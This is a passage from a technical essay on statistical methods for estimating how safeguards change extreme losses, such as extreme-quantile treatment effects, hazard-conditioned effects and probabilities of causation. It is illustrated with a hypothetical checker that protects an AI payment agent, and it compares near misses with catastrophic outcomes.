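3. Estimate an intermediate quantile q(1 − τ) for each group, one that lies in the tail but still has many losses above it.
4. Use the losses above it to estimate γ, the index of how heavy the tail is, for each group.
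5. Extrapolate from the intermediate quantile to the extreme one in each group, and subtract.

The fourth step uses what they call the causal Hill estimator. For the protected group it is

γ̂₁ = (1 / nτ) × Σ (Dᵢ / πᵢ) × log(Yᵢ / q₁(1 − τ))

where n is the total number of units and the sum covers only losses above q₁(1 − τ). This is a weighted average of how far the large losses exceed the threshold, on a logarithmic scale. It works because, under a power law, the chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by a factor of more than eˢ is e^(−s/γ). The logarithms therefore follow an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both γ. With k independent, equally weighted losses above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about γ/√k.

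The last step follows from the same power law. A share τ of units exceed q(1 − τ). For only a share p to exceed some larger loss, the chance has to fall by a factor of τ/p, and under the power law this takes a loss (τ/p)^γ times as large:

q(1 − p) ≈ q(1 − τ) × (τ/p)^γ

Suppose the company gives the checker to a random 500 of 1,000 customers and adds up each customer's losses over a year, in thousands of dollars. It wants to extrapolate from the 95% quantile to the 99.95% quantile, so τ/p = 0.05 / 0.0005 = 100.

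| | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 10 | 8 |
| γ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Multiplier, 100^γ | 10 | 6.3 |
| 99.95% quantile | 100 | 50 |
| 95% interval for the 99.95% quantile | 41 to 247 | 25 to 104 |

The checker lowers the 95% quantile by a fifth but appears to halve the 99.95% quantile. The larger reduction at the 99.95% quantile comes entirely from the difference of 0.1 between the two groups' values of γ, each estimated from only the 25 customers above that group's 95% quantile. The standard error of the protected group's γ is 0.4/√25 = 0.08, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. The corresponding interval for the protected group's 99.95% quantile runs from about 25 to 104, and the upper end is above the estimate for unprotected customers. The interval for the ratio of the protected group's 99.95% quantile to the unprotected group's runs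 from 0.16 to 1.60, so the effect could be anything from an 84% reduction to a 60% increase. Including uncertainty about the 95% quantiles would widen these intervals slightly.

The method still needs far fewer customers than counting does. By the same formula, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting this effect with about 2,900 customers in each group. If it only counted losses above $100,000, it would need roughly 30,000. But this tenfold reduction depends on the power law holding from $10,000 to $100,000.

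### What the method assumes

Like most methods for observational data, this one requires unconfoundedness and overlap. Limited overlap is a particular problem in the tail. If the checker covers 99% of one kind of use, each unprotected unit of that kind gets a weight of 100, and one large loss among them can determine the estimate of γ. Even much smaller weights reduce precision. In the payroll example, 24 of the 25 protected severe incidents have a weight of 1.25 and one has a weight of 5, so together they provide about as much information as 20 equally weighted incidents.

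Deuber and colleagues also assume that losses vary continuously and that both tails are heavy. Their confidence intervals need a further condition on how quickly each tail approaches a power law. The relative error of the extreme quantile grows with the logarithm of τ/p, which limits how far the extrapolation can go. The formula can't show whether the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded loss.

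The analyst also has to choose the threshold. A high threshold leaves few losses for estimating γ, which makes the estimate vary a lot, while a low one biases it by including everyday losses that don't follow the power law. Deuber and colleagues recommend plotting the estimates against the number of losses used and choosing the first region where they are stable. They advise keeping this number fairly small because their confidence intervals don't account for the bias. The analyst should fix the rule for choosing the threshold before seeing which group had the safeguard, since otherwise it is easy to choose a stable region that favors the safeguard.

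### Simulations and college wages

Deuber and colleagues tested the method on simulated samples of 1,000 to 5,000 units from three heavy-tailed models. They estimated effects at quantiles with five, one, or fewer than one expected observations beyond them. The method had the lowest mean squared error in almost every setting, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect close to 90% of the time. Zhang's intervals did well with five expected observations but often missed the true effect at the more extreme quantiles. A version of the extrapolation that estimated γ with the Pickands estimator did worst, so accuracy depends heavily on how γ is estimated.

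All three models satisfy the assumption of heavy tails. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) also tested light-tailed models. With samples of 1,000, the causal Hill method had a smaller mean squared error than Firpo's estimator in eight of nine heavy-tailed cases and a larger one in eight of nine light-tailed cases. An analyst who wrongly assumes a heavy tail would therefore usually do better with Firpo's estimator, which does not extrapolate.

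Deuber and colleagues then estimated how college affects very high hourly wages at age 30, using data on 805 American men, 432 of whom had attended college. They adjusted for 19 background variables, including test scores and parents' education. The estimated effect was positive and grew steadily from the 99% quantile to the 99.9% quantile, and the 90% intervals lay mostly above zero. At the two highest quantiles, the intervals were considerably narrower than Zhang's. But on average, fewer than one man in a sample of 805 would earn more than the 99.9% quantile, so the estimate there depends heavily on the power law.

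Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, used the same estimator on these data and estimated an effect of $18 an hour at the 99% quantile and $44 at the 99.9% quantile. They estimated γ as 0.25 with college and 0.15 without. Their figures imply intermediate quantiles of about $32 with college and $25 without, a difference of $7. If γ had been 0.2 in both groups, the effect at the 99.9% quantile would have been about $17. Most of the $44 therefore comes from the 0.10 difference between the two estimates of γ, which is less than two standard errors from zero by the simple formula.

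These two analyses also show that the threshold rule leaves room for judgment. Both looked for the first stable region, but Deuber and colleagues used the top 10.6% of wages and Wang and colleagues the top 6.2%. Part of the difference may come from how they estimated the propensity scores. Wang and colleagues leave confidence intervals that account for the choice of threshold to future work.

### Tails that may not be heavy

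Some safeguards cap losses. If the company limits what its agent can pay to $50,000, the tail of losses under the safeguard is bounded and its true γ is negative. The causal Hill estimator can only give positive estimates of γ, so it could extrapolate to losses far above the cap.

Li and Castro-Camilo's method, the tail-calibrated inverse estimating equation, allows γ to be positive, zero or negative. Deuber and colleagues estimate an intermediate quantile and then extrapolate from it. Li and Castro-Camilo instead solve a single equation for the extreme quantile, which sets the modeled share of losses below it equal to the target share. Below a threshold u, the equation uses the weighted data. Above it, it uses a generalized Pareto distribution, for which

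q(1 − p) = u + (σ/γ) × [(τ/p)^γ − 1]

where σ sets the scale of losses above u and τ is the share of units that exceed u. When γ is negative, the quantile approaches a ceiling of u + σ/|γ| as p shrinks.

In simulations with 1,000 units, this method had a lower mean squared error than the causal Hill, Pickands and Firpo estimators in all 18 combinations of model and quantile, but it underestimated the effect on average in all nine heavy-tailed cases. In one test with a true effect of 45, even the best method had a typical error of about 19. The proof that the method's errors are approximately normal assumes that the errors in all the auxiliary estimates shrink like 1/√n. A tail fitted to k large losses usually has errors that shrink like 1/√k, which is much slower, so the proof may not justify the intervals at very extreme quantiles. In the simulations, however, the intervals contained the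 true effect about as often as they should.

Li and Castro-Camilo also compared extreme rainfall at 23 Austrian weather stations in 1950–1980 and 1995–2020, adjusting for atmospheric circulation. The estimated change in the 99% quantile is negative at six stations, and at three of these the whole interval lies below zero. At 12 stations the whole interval lies above zero. These results support an increase in the region as a whole but not at every station, so they are less consistent than the paper's conclusion that the method "consistently identifies positive shifts in the upper tail".

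### When a fixed cost changes the answer

Suppose the company adds a fixed $5,000 investigation cost to every customer's losses, whether or not they had the checker. Every quantile rises by $5,000 in both groups, so the true effect stays the same. The causal Hill estimate changes because it uses ratios of losses to the threshold, and adding a constant brings those ratios closer to 1. In the worked example, if losses above the thresholds follow exact power laws, the estimate of γ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38 without the checker and from 0.4 to about 0.28 with it, even with a very large sample. The estimated reduction at the 99.95% quantile would fall from about $50,000 to $39,000.

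Yu and colleagues solve this problem by using differences between losses, in which any added constant cancels out. Their estimator of γ measures how far large losses lie above a second, lower quantile. They also replace the extrapolation formula with

q(1 − p) ≈ q(1 − α) + [q(1 − β) − q(1 − α)] × [(α/p)^γ − 1] / [(α/β)^γ − 1]

where α and β are the shares of units above the lower and higher intermediate quantiles. Both changes are necessary, because the original formula depends on the added constant even when the estimate of γ doesn't. In a simulation with 5,000 units, the older method's intervals contained the true effect less and less often as Yu and colleagues added larger constants, while the new method's coverage stayed stable. The new estimates were generally more variable, however, and Yu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

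Zero has a natural meaning for money, so a company that defines its losses carefully may prefer the older method, which is more precise. The newer method is more useful when the zero point is arbitrary, as with a harm score that could start at either 0 or 100.

### Effects that differ between groups

A single quantile effect for all customers can hide large differences between them. Wang and colleagues estimate separate effects for people with different characteristics. In the wage data, the estimated effect of college at the 99% quantile ranged from about $10 to $30 an hour across 18 profiles, compared with $18 overall. The estimate was larger for men from the Northeast and for people with higher scores on one part of an aptitude test, and it hardly varied with family income. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these estimates, so it's hard to know how much of the variation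 is real.

The method assumes that the high quantiles of the outcome are linear in the recorded features. Under mild further conditions, this implies that everyone in a treatment group has the same γ. The assumption lets the method pool large outcomes from people with different features, which it needs to do when data are scarce. But the assumption would fit poorly if payroll losses had a heavier tail than scheduling losses, one of the differences the company would most like to detect.

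Extrapolation also needs large samples. In simulations with 1,000 people and an expected 0.5 observations beyond the quantile, the version of extrapolation that Wang and colleagues recommend as a default had average errors 29% to 59% larger than plain weighted quantile regression in two of three models. Plain regression still wasn't a good choice, because it systematically underestimated the effect. With 50,000 people, extrapolation was more accurate in all three models.

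### Comparing only how fast the tails decay

*Treatment Effects in Extreme Regimes* (Aloui, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) defines the extreme treatment effect as γ₁ − γ₀, without using quantiles. A positive value means the treatment makes the tail heavier. The paper's example is a drug that helps on average but makes serious reactions more common, with γ = 1.5 for treated patients and 0.5 for the others. These numbers are badly chosen, because a distribution whose upper tail has γ = 1.5 has no finite average, but the point holds for values below 1.

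The measure's one real advantage is that it requires only "tail unconfoundedness", so the analyst must record the confounders that affect the tail but can ignore those that affect only ordinary outcomes. This may not help much for AI agents, because the features that matter most for severe losses, such as access to a bank account, probably also affect which agents get the safeguard.

The measure leaves out too much to judge a safeguard by. A safeguard that halves every loss doesn't change γ, so its extreme treatment effect is zero. A negative value can also be misleading. Suppose a safeguard lowers γ from 0.5 to 0.4 but doubles the 95% quantile. The two curves cross where 2 × r^0.4 = r^0.5, with r = τ/p, which gives r = 1,024. The safeguard would therefore raise every quantile from 95% up to the loss that about one customer in 20,000 exceeds.

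### Do AI incident logs fit these methods?

These estimators have been tried on wages, rainfall and simulated data, so their suitability for AI logs has to be judged from their assumptions. The most basic assumption is that severity is measured as an amount, but many logs record it as a grade from 1 to 5. Suppose 20 incidents are grade 4 and five are grade 5. With grade 3 as the threshold, the Hill formula gives γ ≈ 0.33, and extrapolating to a probability 100 times smaller gives a "grade" of about 14. If the same grades were labelled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, γ would be about 2.8. Both values of γ are meaningless because the grades only show which incidents are more severe, not by how much. With graded data, the company should compare the rates of incidents at or above each grade and not extrapolate.

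Dollar losses are much better suited, but nearly all sessions end in no loss. If one session in 10,000 has an incident, the 99.9% quantile is zero with and without the checker, so the logarithm in the Hill formula is undefined. The intermediate quantile has to be above zero in both groups. The earlier comparison had 1,000 incidents among ten million unprotected sessions and 500 among ten million protected ones. For each group, the company could use the loss that one session in 100,000 exceeds, which leaves 100 losses above it. The formal theory assumes a continuous outcome, but a cluster of zeros far below the threshold probably does little harm.

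Applying the method to logged incidents alone would bring back the selection problem described earlier. Since 5% of each group's incidents lie above its 95% quantile, the analyst would be comparing the 50th-largest of the 1,000 unprotected losses with the 25th-largest of the 500 protected ones. If the checker prevented only small incidents and γ were 0.5, the quantile would appear to rise by about 41% even though the checker had no effect on large losses.

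The choice of unit can change the result just as much. Suppose each customer has 1,000 sessions a year and one session in 10,000 ends in a loss. The 99.95% quantile of losses per session is zero, while the 99.95% quantile of yearly losses per customer might be $100,000. If large losses are rare and independent, an extreme yearly total almost always comes from a single extreme session, so the top one in 2,000 customers corresponds to about the top one in two million sessions. Any claim about a quantile should therefore state the unit and the period. Yearly losses per customer are a sensible choice if the company wants to know whether its product could ruin someone financially.

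Yearly totals also combine each customer's related losses. But if one attack hits many customers, the formula γ/√k understates the uncertainty, as the Poisson formula does for clustered incidents.

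## What is gained by conditioning on an extreme hazard or outcome?

Estimators of extreme quantiles sort customers by how much they lost, so they can't show how the checker performs in a strong attack. To measure that, the company has to sort sessions by the strength of the attack they faced. Every strong attack then provides evidence, even if it caused no loss. If the company records 200 strong attacks and ten of them end in severe losses, a count of severe incidents uses only those ten, while the average loss per attack uses all 200.

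Sorting sessions by attack strength also avoids the selection problem with logged incidents, as long as the checker doesn't affect how strong the attacks are. Under random assignment, the protected and unprotected sessions with strong attacks are still comparable.

### Effects that grow with the hazard

Tan and colleagues describe the hazard with a list of numbers, U. For the company, these might be the numbers of hostile documents and fraudulent payment requests that reach a customer in a day. The strength of the hazard, ‖U‖, is their sum. Y(1) is the customer's loss with the checker, and Y(0) is the loss without it.

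If losses keep growing with the strength of the attack, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) in attacks stronger than some threshold t does not approach a fixed value as t increases. Suppose each hostile document costs a customer $20 without the checker and $8 with it. The checker then saves $12,000 in an attack of 1,000 documents and $120,000 in an attack of 10,000, so no single dollar figure describes its effect on extreme attacks.

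Tan and colleagues therefore assume that average losses in strong hazards grow as a power of the hazard's strength, so that doubling the strength multiplies losses by 2^α. They cite research in which landslide volume follows a power of rainfall intensity and hurricane losses follow a power of wind speed. Dividing by t^α gives the normalized extreme treatment effect:

NETE = limit, as t → ∞, of E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) / t^α | ‖U‖ > t]

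The condition after the bar restricts the average to hazards stronger than t. For a large t, the average effect in those hazards is about t^α × NETE. Tan and colleagues explain in their conference slides that when Y is a loss, a negative NETE means the policy makes losses less sensitive to extreme events. If losses stop growing with the hazard, α is 0 and NETE is the ordinary average effect in extreme hazards.

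### Splitting the effect in two

For any one attack,

(Y(1) − Y(0)) / t^α = (Y(1) − Y(0)) / ‖U‖^α × (‖U‖ / t)^α

The first factor is the checker's effect relative to the attack's strength. In strong attacks, the average of this factor depends only on the customer and the attack's direction (its mix of components, such as 90% documents and 10% payment requests). The second factor measures how far the attack exceeds the threshold.

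Tan and colleagues assume that U has a multivariate heavy tail in which direction and strength become independent as hazards grow. The average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages, so the company can estimate the two factors separately.

Beyond a high threshold, the chance that an attack exceeds t by a factor of more than r is r^(−β), where β = 1/γ. This γ describes the tail of the hazard, not the tail of the losses. The average of the second factor is then

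1 + ∫₁^∞ α r^(α−1) × r^(−β) dr = 1 + α / (β − α) = β / (β − α) = 1 / (1 − αγ)

and NETE is the effect averaged over hazard directions, multiplied by 1 / (1 − αγ).

In the example, α is 1 and the first factor is −$12 per document. If γ is 0.5, the multiplier is 2, because attacks of more than t documents contain 2t documents on average. NETE is therefore −24, so the checker saves an average of $24,000 per attack in attacks of more than 1,000 documents.

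### An unstable multiplier

The multiplier is finite only if αγ is less than 1, and it grows very quickly as αγ approaches 1. With α = 1:

| β | γ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 21 |

Suppose the company estimates γ as 0.833 from its 100 strongest attacks. The standard error is about 0.083, so the 95% interval for γ runs from 0.67 to 0.997, and the multiplier could be anywhere from 3 to 300. The multiplier is also sensitive to small errors in α. When β is 1.2, estimating α as 1.1 instead of 1 doubles the multiplier from 6 to 12.

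The multiplier depends only on the hazard, so it is the same with and without the checker and cancels out when the effect is expressed as a percentage reduction. Cutting the loss per document from $20 to $8 is a 60% reduction whatever the value of γ. The company needs the multiplier only to estimate the effect in dollars, for example to decide how much insurance to buy.

### The weighted and doubly robust estimators

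Tan and colleagues propose two estimators that share most of their steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves. Use the first half to fit a propensity score π and a model that predicts Y / ‖U‖^α from the customer's features, the hazard's direction and whether the checker was on.
2. In the second half, keep only the hazards stronger than t.
3. Estimate the average effect over hazard directions from these hazards.
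4. Estimate γ from the strongest hazards with an unweighted version of the causal Hill estimator, and multiply the result of step 3 by 1 / (1 − αγ).

The estimators differ in step 3. The weighted one averages

(Y / ‖U‖^α) × [D/π − (1 − D)/(1 − π)]

where D again indicates whether the checker was on. The doubly robust one starts from the effect that the model predicts and corrects it using the model's errors, weighted in the same way. Suppose the model correctly predicts a loss of $20 per document without the checker but predicts $10 with it, when the true figure is $8. The predicted effect is −$10, the protected sessions have an average error of −$2, and the corrected effect is −$12. This estimator needs only one of its two models to be right, either the propensity score or the model of losses.

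Tan and colleagues divide the loss in each strong attack by a power of that attack's strength before averaging. If they instead averaged the losses directly and then divided by t^α, an attack 50 times stronger than the threshold would count 50 times as much as one at the threshold when α is 1, and the average would have infinite variance when β is 2α or less.

Their method still needs a lot of data. In the more favorable of the two cases they analyze, with α known, the bound on the error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+β)) when β is above 1. If β is 1.5, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

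### Simulated storms and real waves

Tan and colleagues first used fully simulated data, with hazards of five or ten components and true values of NETE between 1.67 and 5. Over 50 repetitions, their estimators generally had a lower mean squared error than naive versions, and the doubly robust one did best in most settings. It also did well when they drew hazards from a distribution that violates the assumptions behind their error bounds. But in some of those settings, the error rose with more data. They attribute this to their rule for choosing the threshold.

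The second test used 2,894 real measurements of wave and surge heights off southwest England as the hazards, but the treatment and outcome were still simulated. The treatment raised the outcome by (wave height)^α₁ × (surge height)^α₂, so α is α₁ + α₂ and the true NETE is positive. Tan and colleagues estimated NETE from 1,000 measurements and used the true exponents to calculate a reference value from the other 1,894.

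| α₁, α₂ | Reference | Weighted | Doubly robust | Naive weighted | Naive doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 27.34 | 41.93 |
| 1, 3 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 15.68 | 17.04 |
| 2.5, 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 26.06 | 31.64 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 9.46 | 7.91 |

The naive estimates are about 40 to 320 times the reference values. Six of the eight new estimates are within a factor of two of the reference, but both estimates in the second row are more than three times the reference. Tan and colleagues say the doubly robust estimates deviate by at most 0.3, which is a large error when the reference values are between 0.13 and 0.20.

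The test is also weak evidence about extremes because its threshold was very low. The paper's rule sets the threshold at 0.25 × n^(γ/(1+2γ)). The first two reference values are positive with α = 4, so the estimate of γ used for them must be below 0.25, and the threshold must be below 0.9. Tan and colleagues had scaled the heights so that about 90% of the waves, and about 90% of the surges, were above 1, so at least 90% of the observations counted as extreme. If the threshold was similarly low in the 1,000 training observations, this probably explains much of the naive estimators' error, because they would have averaged over nearly all the data and divided by a high power of a number below 1.

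The reference values come from the same formula as the new estimates, so the test couldn't have revealed a failure of the formula. A stronger test would use a real intervention and check the predicted effect under hazards stronger than any in the training data.

### Would it work for attacks on AI agents?

The company would first have to measure U. Weather stations record wind whether or not a town has flood defenses, but if only the checker counts hostile documents, the company knows the strength of attacks only in protected sessions. It would have to scan the documents in every session the same way. Even then, the number of hostile documents is a poor measure of strength if one clever document does more damage than many crude ones.

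If the company instead inferred the hazard from losses its model couldn't explain, the result could depend on the model. Uehara (2026), in *Stop Suppressing the Tail*, estimated the tail index from such residuals in a simulated data set. Changing the method for estimating average outcomes moved the index from about −0.4, a bounded tail, to 0.28, a heavy one. Uehara's alternative doesn't use these residuals, and it does not extrapolate if the estimated index varies too much with the number of extreme values included. It did not extrapolate from a set of real motor-insurance claims, measured on a logarithmic scale. A similar limit on extrapolation would be a sensible addition to NETE.

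**Safeguards that go where attacks are strong.** U must also be independent of the safeguard and of the customer's features. Suppose half of all customers have the checker, but 90% of those who come under strong attack do, because the company gave it to customers it was worried about. If none of the recorded features predicts attacks, every customer gets a propensity score of 0.5. The weighted estimator then gives

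0.9 × 8 / 0.5 − 0.1 × 20 / 0.5 = 14.4 − 4 = +10.4

so the checker appears to add $10.40 to the loss per document, when it really saves $12. The doubly robust estimator would still give −12 if its model of losses were right. Assigning the checker by coin flip would prevent the error.

Assigning the checker to customers by coin flip doesn't stop attackers from reacting to it. If they send three times as many documents to protected customers, those customers lose 3 × $8 = $24 for every $20 that unprotected customers lose. The checker has increased losses by 20%, but the per-document comparison still shows a 60% reduction. To include the attackers' reaction, the company should compare total losses in the two groups without dividing by attack strength.

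Extreme losses may not follow the power law. A customer can't lose more than its accounts hold, so losses must stop growing at some point. The checker may also stop working under heavier attacks. If it stalls when more than 10,000 documents arrive in an hour, and the strongest recorded attack had 5,000, the estimate will be far too optimistic and the recorded data won't contain any sign of the problem.

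Even if the power law holds, the company has to estimate α. Tan and colleagues regress the logarithm of the outcome's size on the logarithm of the hazard's strength and use the slope as their estimate. They acknowledge that this heuristic has no theoretical guarantee. Zero has no logarithm, so the regression leaves out attacks that cause no loss, which can bias the slope. If α is off by 0.2, the estimated effect will be off by a factor of 2.5 when the company extrapolates to attacks 100 times stronger.

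**Confounders with heavy tails.** *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes Under General Conditions* (Leimenstoll and Schienle, 2026) studies linear models in which a hidden factor affects two variables. If the hidden factor has a light tail, its influence on the paper's measure of causation fades as events become more extreme. If its tail is heavy enough, it can produce the same pattern in the extremes as a direct causal effect. Customer size could be such a factor for AI agents, because a few customers are thousands of times larger than the rest, attract stronger attacks and have more to lose. The paper shows that a suitable proxy for the hidden factor can solve this problem, so a company that doesn't know its customers' wealth might use their number of employees.

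The company could avoid estimating α by conditioning on something simpler than an attack. In *CTE2*, Miao, Chen and Li compare average outcomes with and without treatment among units with a covariate above a high quantile. The company could make this comparison among the 1% of customers with the largest bank balances, since it can record balances before it switches on the checker. This would show whether the checker protects the customers with the most to lose, but not whether it withstands a strong attack.

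### Comparing the worst outcomes

*Estimations of the Conditional Tail Average Treatment Effect* (2021) conditions on the outcome instead of the hazard. It defines the effect as the difference between the average of the largest outcomes with treatment and the average of the largest outcomes without it. The company could compare the average loss in the worst millionth of protected sessions with the average loss in the worst millionth of unprotected sessions. In the earlier comparison of ten million sessions per group, those are the ten sessions with severe losses in each group. If the losses are equally large in both groups, the effect is zero.

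This comparison takes the same share of all sessions from each group, so it avoids the bias that comes from comparing logged incidents. But the worst sessions in the two groups may have little in common. The protected ones could all involve attacks while the unprotected ones all involve misplaced decimal points, so the comparison doesn't show what the checker does in either situation.

### Would the checker have prevented this loss?

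After a severe loss in an unprotected session, the customer may ask whether the checker would have prevented it. Climate scientists are similarly asked whether greenhouse gas emissions caused a heat wave. In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) propose answering such questions with the probability of necessary causation (PN), which is the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the event occurred. For the company, the cause is the absence of the checker.

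Let p₁ be the severe rate without the checker, p₀ the rate with it, and RR = p₁/p₀ the risk ratio. Under two assumptions,

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

Suppose the rate of severe losses is 4 per million sessions without the checker and 1 per million with it, so RR is 4. Of every four severe losses without the checker, one would have happened even with it and three would not, so PN = 3/4.

The first assumption is exogeneity, which holds if the company assigns the checker at random. The second is monotonicity, which here means that the checker never causes a severe loss. If it does cause some, fewer than one in four of the unprotected losses would have happened even with the checker, and 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on PN. For example, if the checker caused half of the severe losses in protected sessions, only 0.5 of the 4 unprotected losses per million would have happened even with the checker,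 and PN would be 87.5%.

If the checker raises the severe rate, the formula gives a negative number, which can't be a probability. Hannart and Naveau's *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) replaces negative values with zero. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) focuses on a ratio that can be negative, so it captures both increases and reductions in risk. A company evaluating a safeguard should also allow negative values, since a zero would hide evidence of harm.

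PN equals the percentage reduction in the severe rate, so it is just as uncertain. With three severe incidents in protected sessions and eight in the same number of unprotected ones, the estimate is 62.5%, but the 95% interval runs from −56% to 94%. Hannart and colleagues note that civil courts set the threshold for PN at 1/2, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 2. These counts give a risk ratio of 2.7 but are far too few to show that the true ratio is above 2.

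PN also averages over all severe losses in unprotected sessions. If the checker catches nearly every misplaced decimal point but few strong attacks, a PN of 75% is too low for a loss caused by a decimal point and too high for one caused by an attack. For a particular loss, the company could replay the recorded session many times with the checker on and see how often the loss recurs, whereas climate scientists can't rerun the Earth and have to use climate models. But the replays wouldn't show what an attacker would have done differently after encountering the checker.

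### Blame and planning need different numbers

A high PN doesn't mean that removing the safeguard will usually lead to disaster. Hannart and colleagues give the example of someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a person a kilometer away. The injury would not have happened without the shot, so PN is close to 1, but such a shot would almost never hit anyone. The probability of sufficient causation (PS) measures this second point. It is the probability that the cause would have produced the event in a case where neither occurred, and under the same assumptions

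PS = 1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

If severe losses occur in 4 per million sessions without the checker and 1 per million with it, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is about 3 in a million. This is the chance that turning off the checker would cause a severe loss in a session that would otherwise have gone well.

Hannart and colleagues illustrate both measures with the European heat wave of 2003. They assume that such a summer would occur once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it, which gives PN = 0.9 and PS = 0.0072. For clarity, they use single figures from wide ranges, which run from 350 to 2,500 years without human influence and from 100 to 1,000 years with it. Because these ranges overlap, PN could be as low as 0. Its highest value, from 2,500 years without human influence and 100 years with it, is 0.96.

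PN and PS both depend on how the event is defined. For at least one such heat wave in 200 years, Hannart and colleagues estimate both at about 0.8, assuming a constant climate in each scenario. Suppose the company runs a million sessions a year, so it expects four severe losses without the checker and one with it. The chance of at least one severe loss in the year is then 98% without the checker and 63% with it, which gives a PN of 36% and a PS of 95% for that event. With the checker, only about a third of the years that had a severe loss would have had none, even though it would have prevented three-quarters of the individual losses.

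Hannart and Naveau also use the probability of necessary and sufficient causation, which under the same assumptions is p₁ − p₀. They propose defining the event by the threshold that maximizes this difference. The method gave a probability of 0.95 for global warming, but it would have given only 0.35 for a 2013 heat wave in Argentina, at a temperature too low to count as extreme. A company shouldn't choose its threshold for severe incidents this way, because it has to set the threshold before it sees the data.

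But when the threshold is fixed in advance, p₁ − p₀ is the most useful of the three probabilities for deciding whether to pay for the checker. Here it is 3 per million sessions, so the checker would prevent about 30 severe losses over ten million sessions.

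## Can ordinary incidents and near misses stand in for catastrophes?

A company that can't wait for dozens of severe losses has to learn about them from events that are easier to collect, such as smaller losses, near misses or failures in tests. These substitutes are a good guide only if catastrophes have the same causes as the common events and the safeguard works about as well against both.

Extrapolating a power law from moderate losses gives reliable estimates of extreme quantiles only if the largest losses follow the same power law. This must hold both with the safeguard and without it.

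### When catastrophes have a different cause

Suppose the agent's own slips cause most of the company's moderate losses. Attacks are much rarer, but their losses have a heavier tail, with γ = 1 compared with 0.5 for slips. The checker stops 90% of slips and no attacks. Over ten million sessions, the expected numbers of losses are:

| Loss above | From slips | From attacks | Total without checker | Total with checker | Reduction |
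|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 110 | 89% |
| $100,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 82% |
| $1 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 45% |
| $10 million | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0101 | 8% |

If an analyst fits a power law to the first two rows and extends it, the checker appears to cut losses above $10 million by 49%, but the true reduction is 8%. The extrapolation also underestimates how often these losses occur, by a factor of about 8 without the checker and 15 with it.

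The company would have trouble noticing the problem, because only one of its eleven unprotected losses above $100,000 comes from an attack. It could sort losses by cause and fit a separate tail to attacks. But with ten attacks above $10,000, the standard error of γ would be 1/√10, or about 0.3, which is too large to extrapolate across three powers of ten.

Many small failures can also add up to a catastrophe. If a faulty update makes the agent pay a $500 invoice twice for each of 20,000 customers, each session's loss is ordinary, but the total is $10 million. The tail of losses per session doesn't reveal this risk, because the total depends on how many customers run the same version. The checker's record on ordinary mistakes may not reveal it either. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent could miss only 1% of ordinary mistakes and still approve all 20,000 duplicate payments.

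### Near misses as surrogate outcomes

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is something researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for using one in a clinical trial. Once we know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve our prediction of the real outcome. Roughly speaking, the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate. For the checker and near misses, this means

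P(severe loss | near misses, checker) = P(severe loss | near misses)

Some good safeguards violate this condition. Suppose attackers get 1,000 fraudulent payments into the agent's queue each year. Staff or banks stop 990 of them, which count as near misses, and the other ten cause severe losses. The company then delays every large payment by 24 hours, and staff use the time to catch eight of the ten that would have caused severe losses. Severe losses fall by 80%, but near misses rise from 990 to 998.

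A safeguard can also reduce near misses while making severe losses more common. If the checker keeps half of the fraudulent payments out of the queue, but staff come to trust it and stop reviewing payments carefully, the share of the remaining fraudulent payments that succeed might rise from 1% to 3%. Near misses would fall from 990 to 485, while severe losses would rise from 10 to 15.

An intervention can improve a surrogate and still worsen the real outcome, even when the two are strongly correlated. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

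### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers relied on near misses long before AI companies did. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

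Later researchers could not find the files behind Heinrich's figures, but his conclusion would be doubtful even if the figures were exact. If most of a factory's minor injuries are paper cuts and most of its deaths are from ladder falls, preventing paper cuts lowers the ratio of minor injuries to deaths without preventing any deaths. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of such disasters.

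Driving researchers have had a similar argument. They fit cars with cameras and sensors, then use events such as hard braking and swerving to study what causes crashes. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argued that mixed collections of such events are unlikely to represent injury and fatal crashes. Knipling and af Wählberg (2019) proposed that, contrary to Heinrich, researchers should assume until shown otherwise that crashes of different types and severities have different causes.

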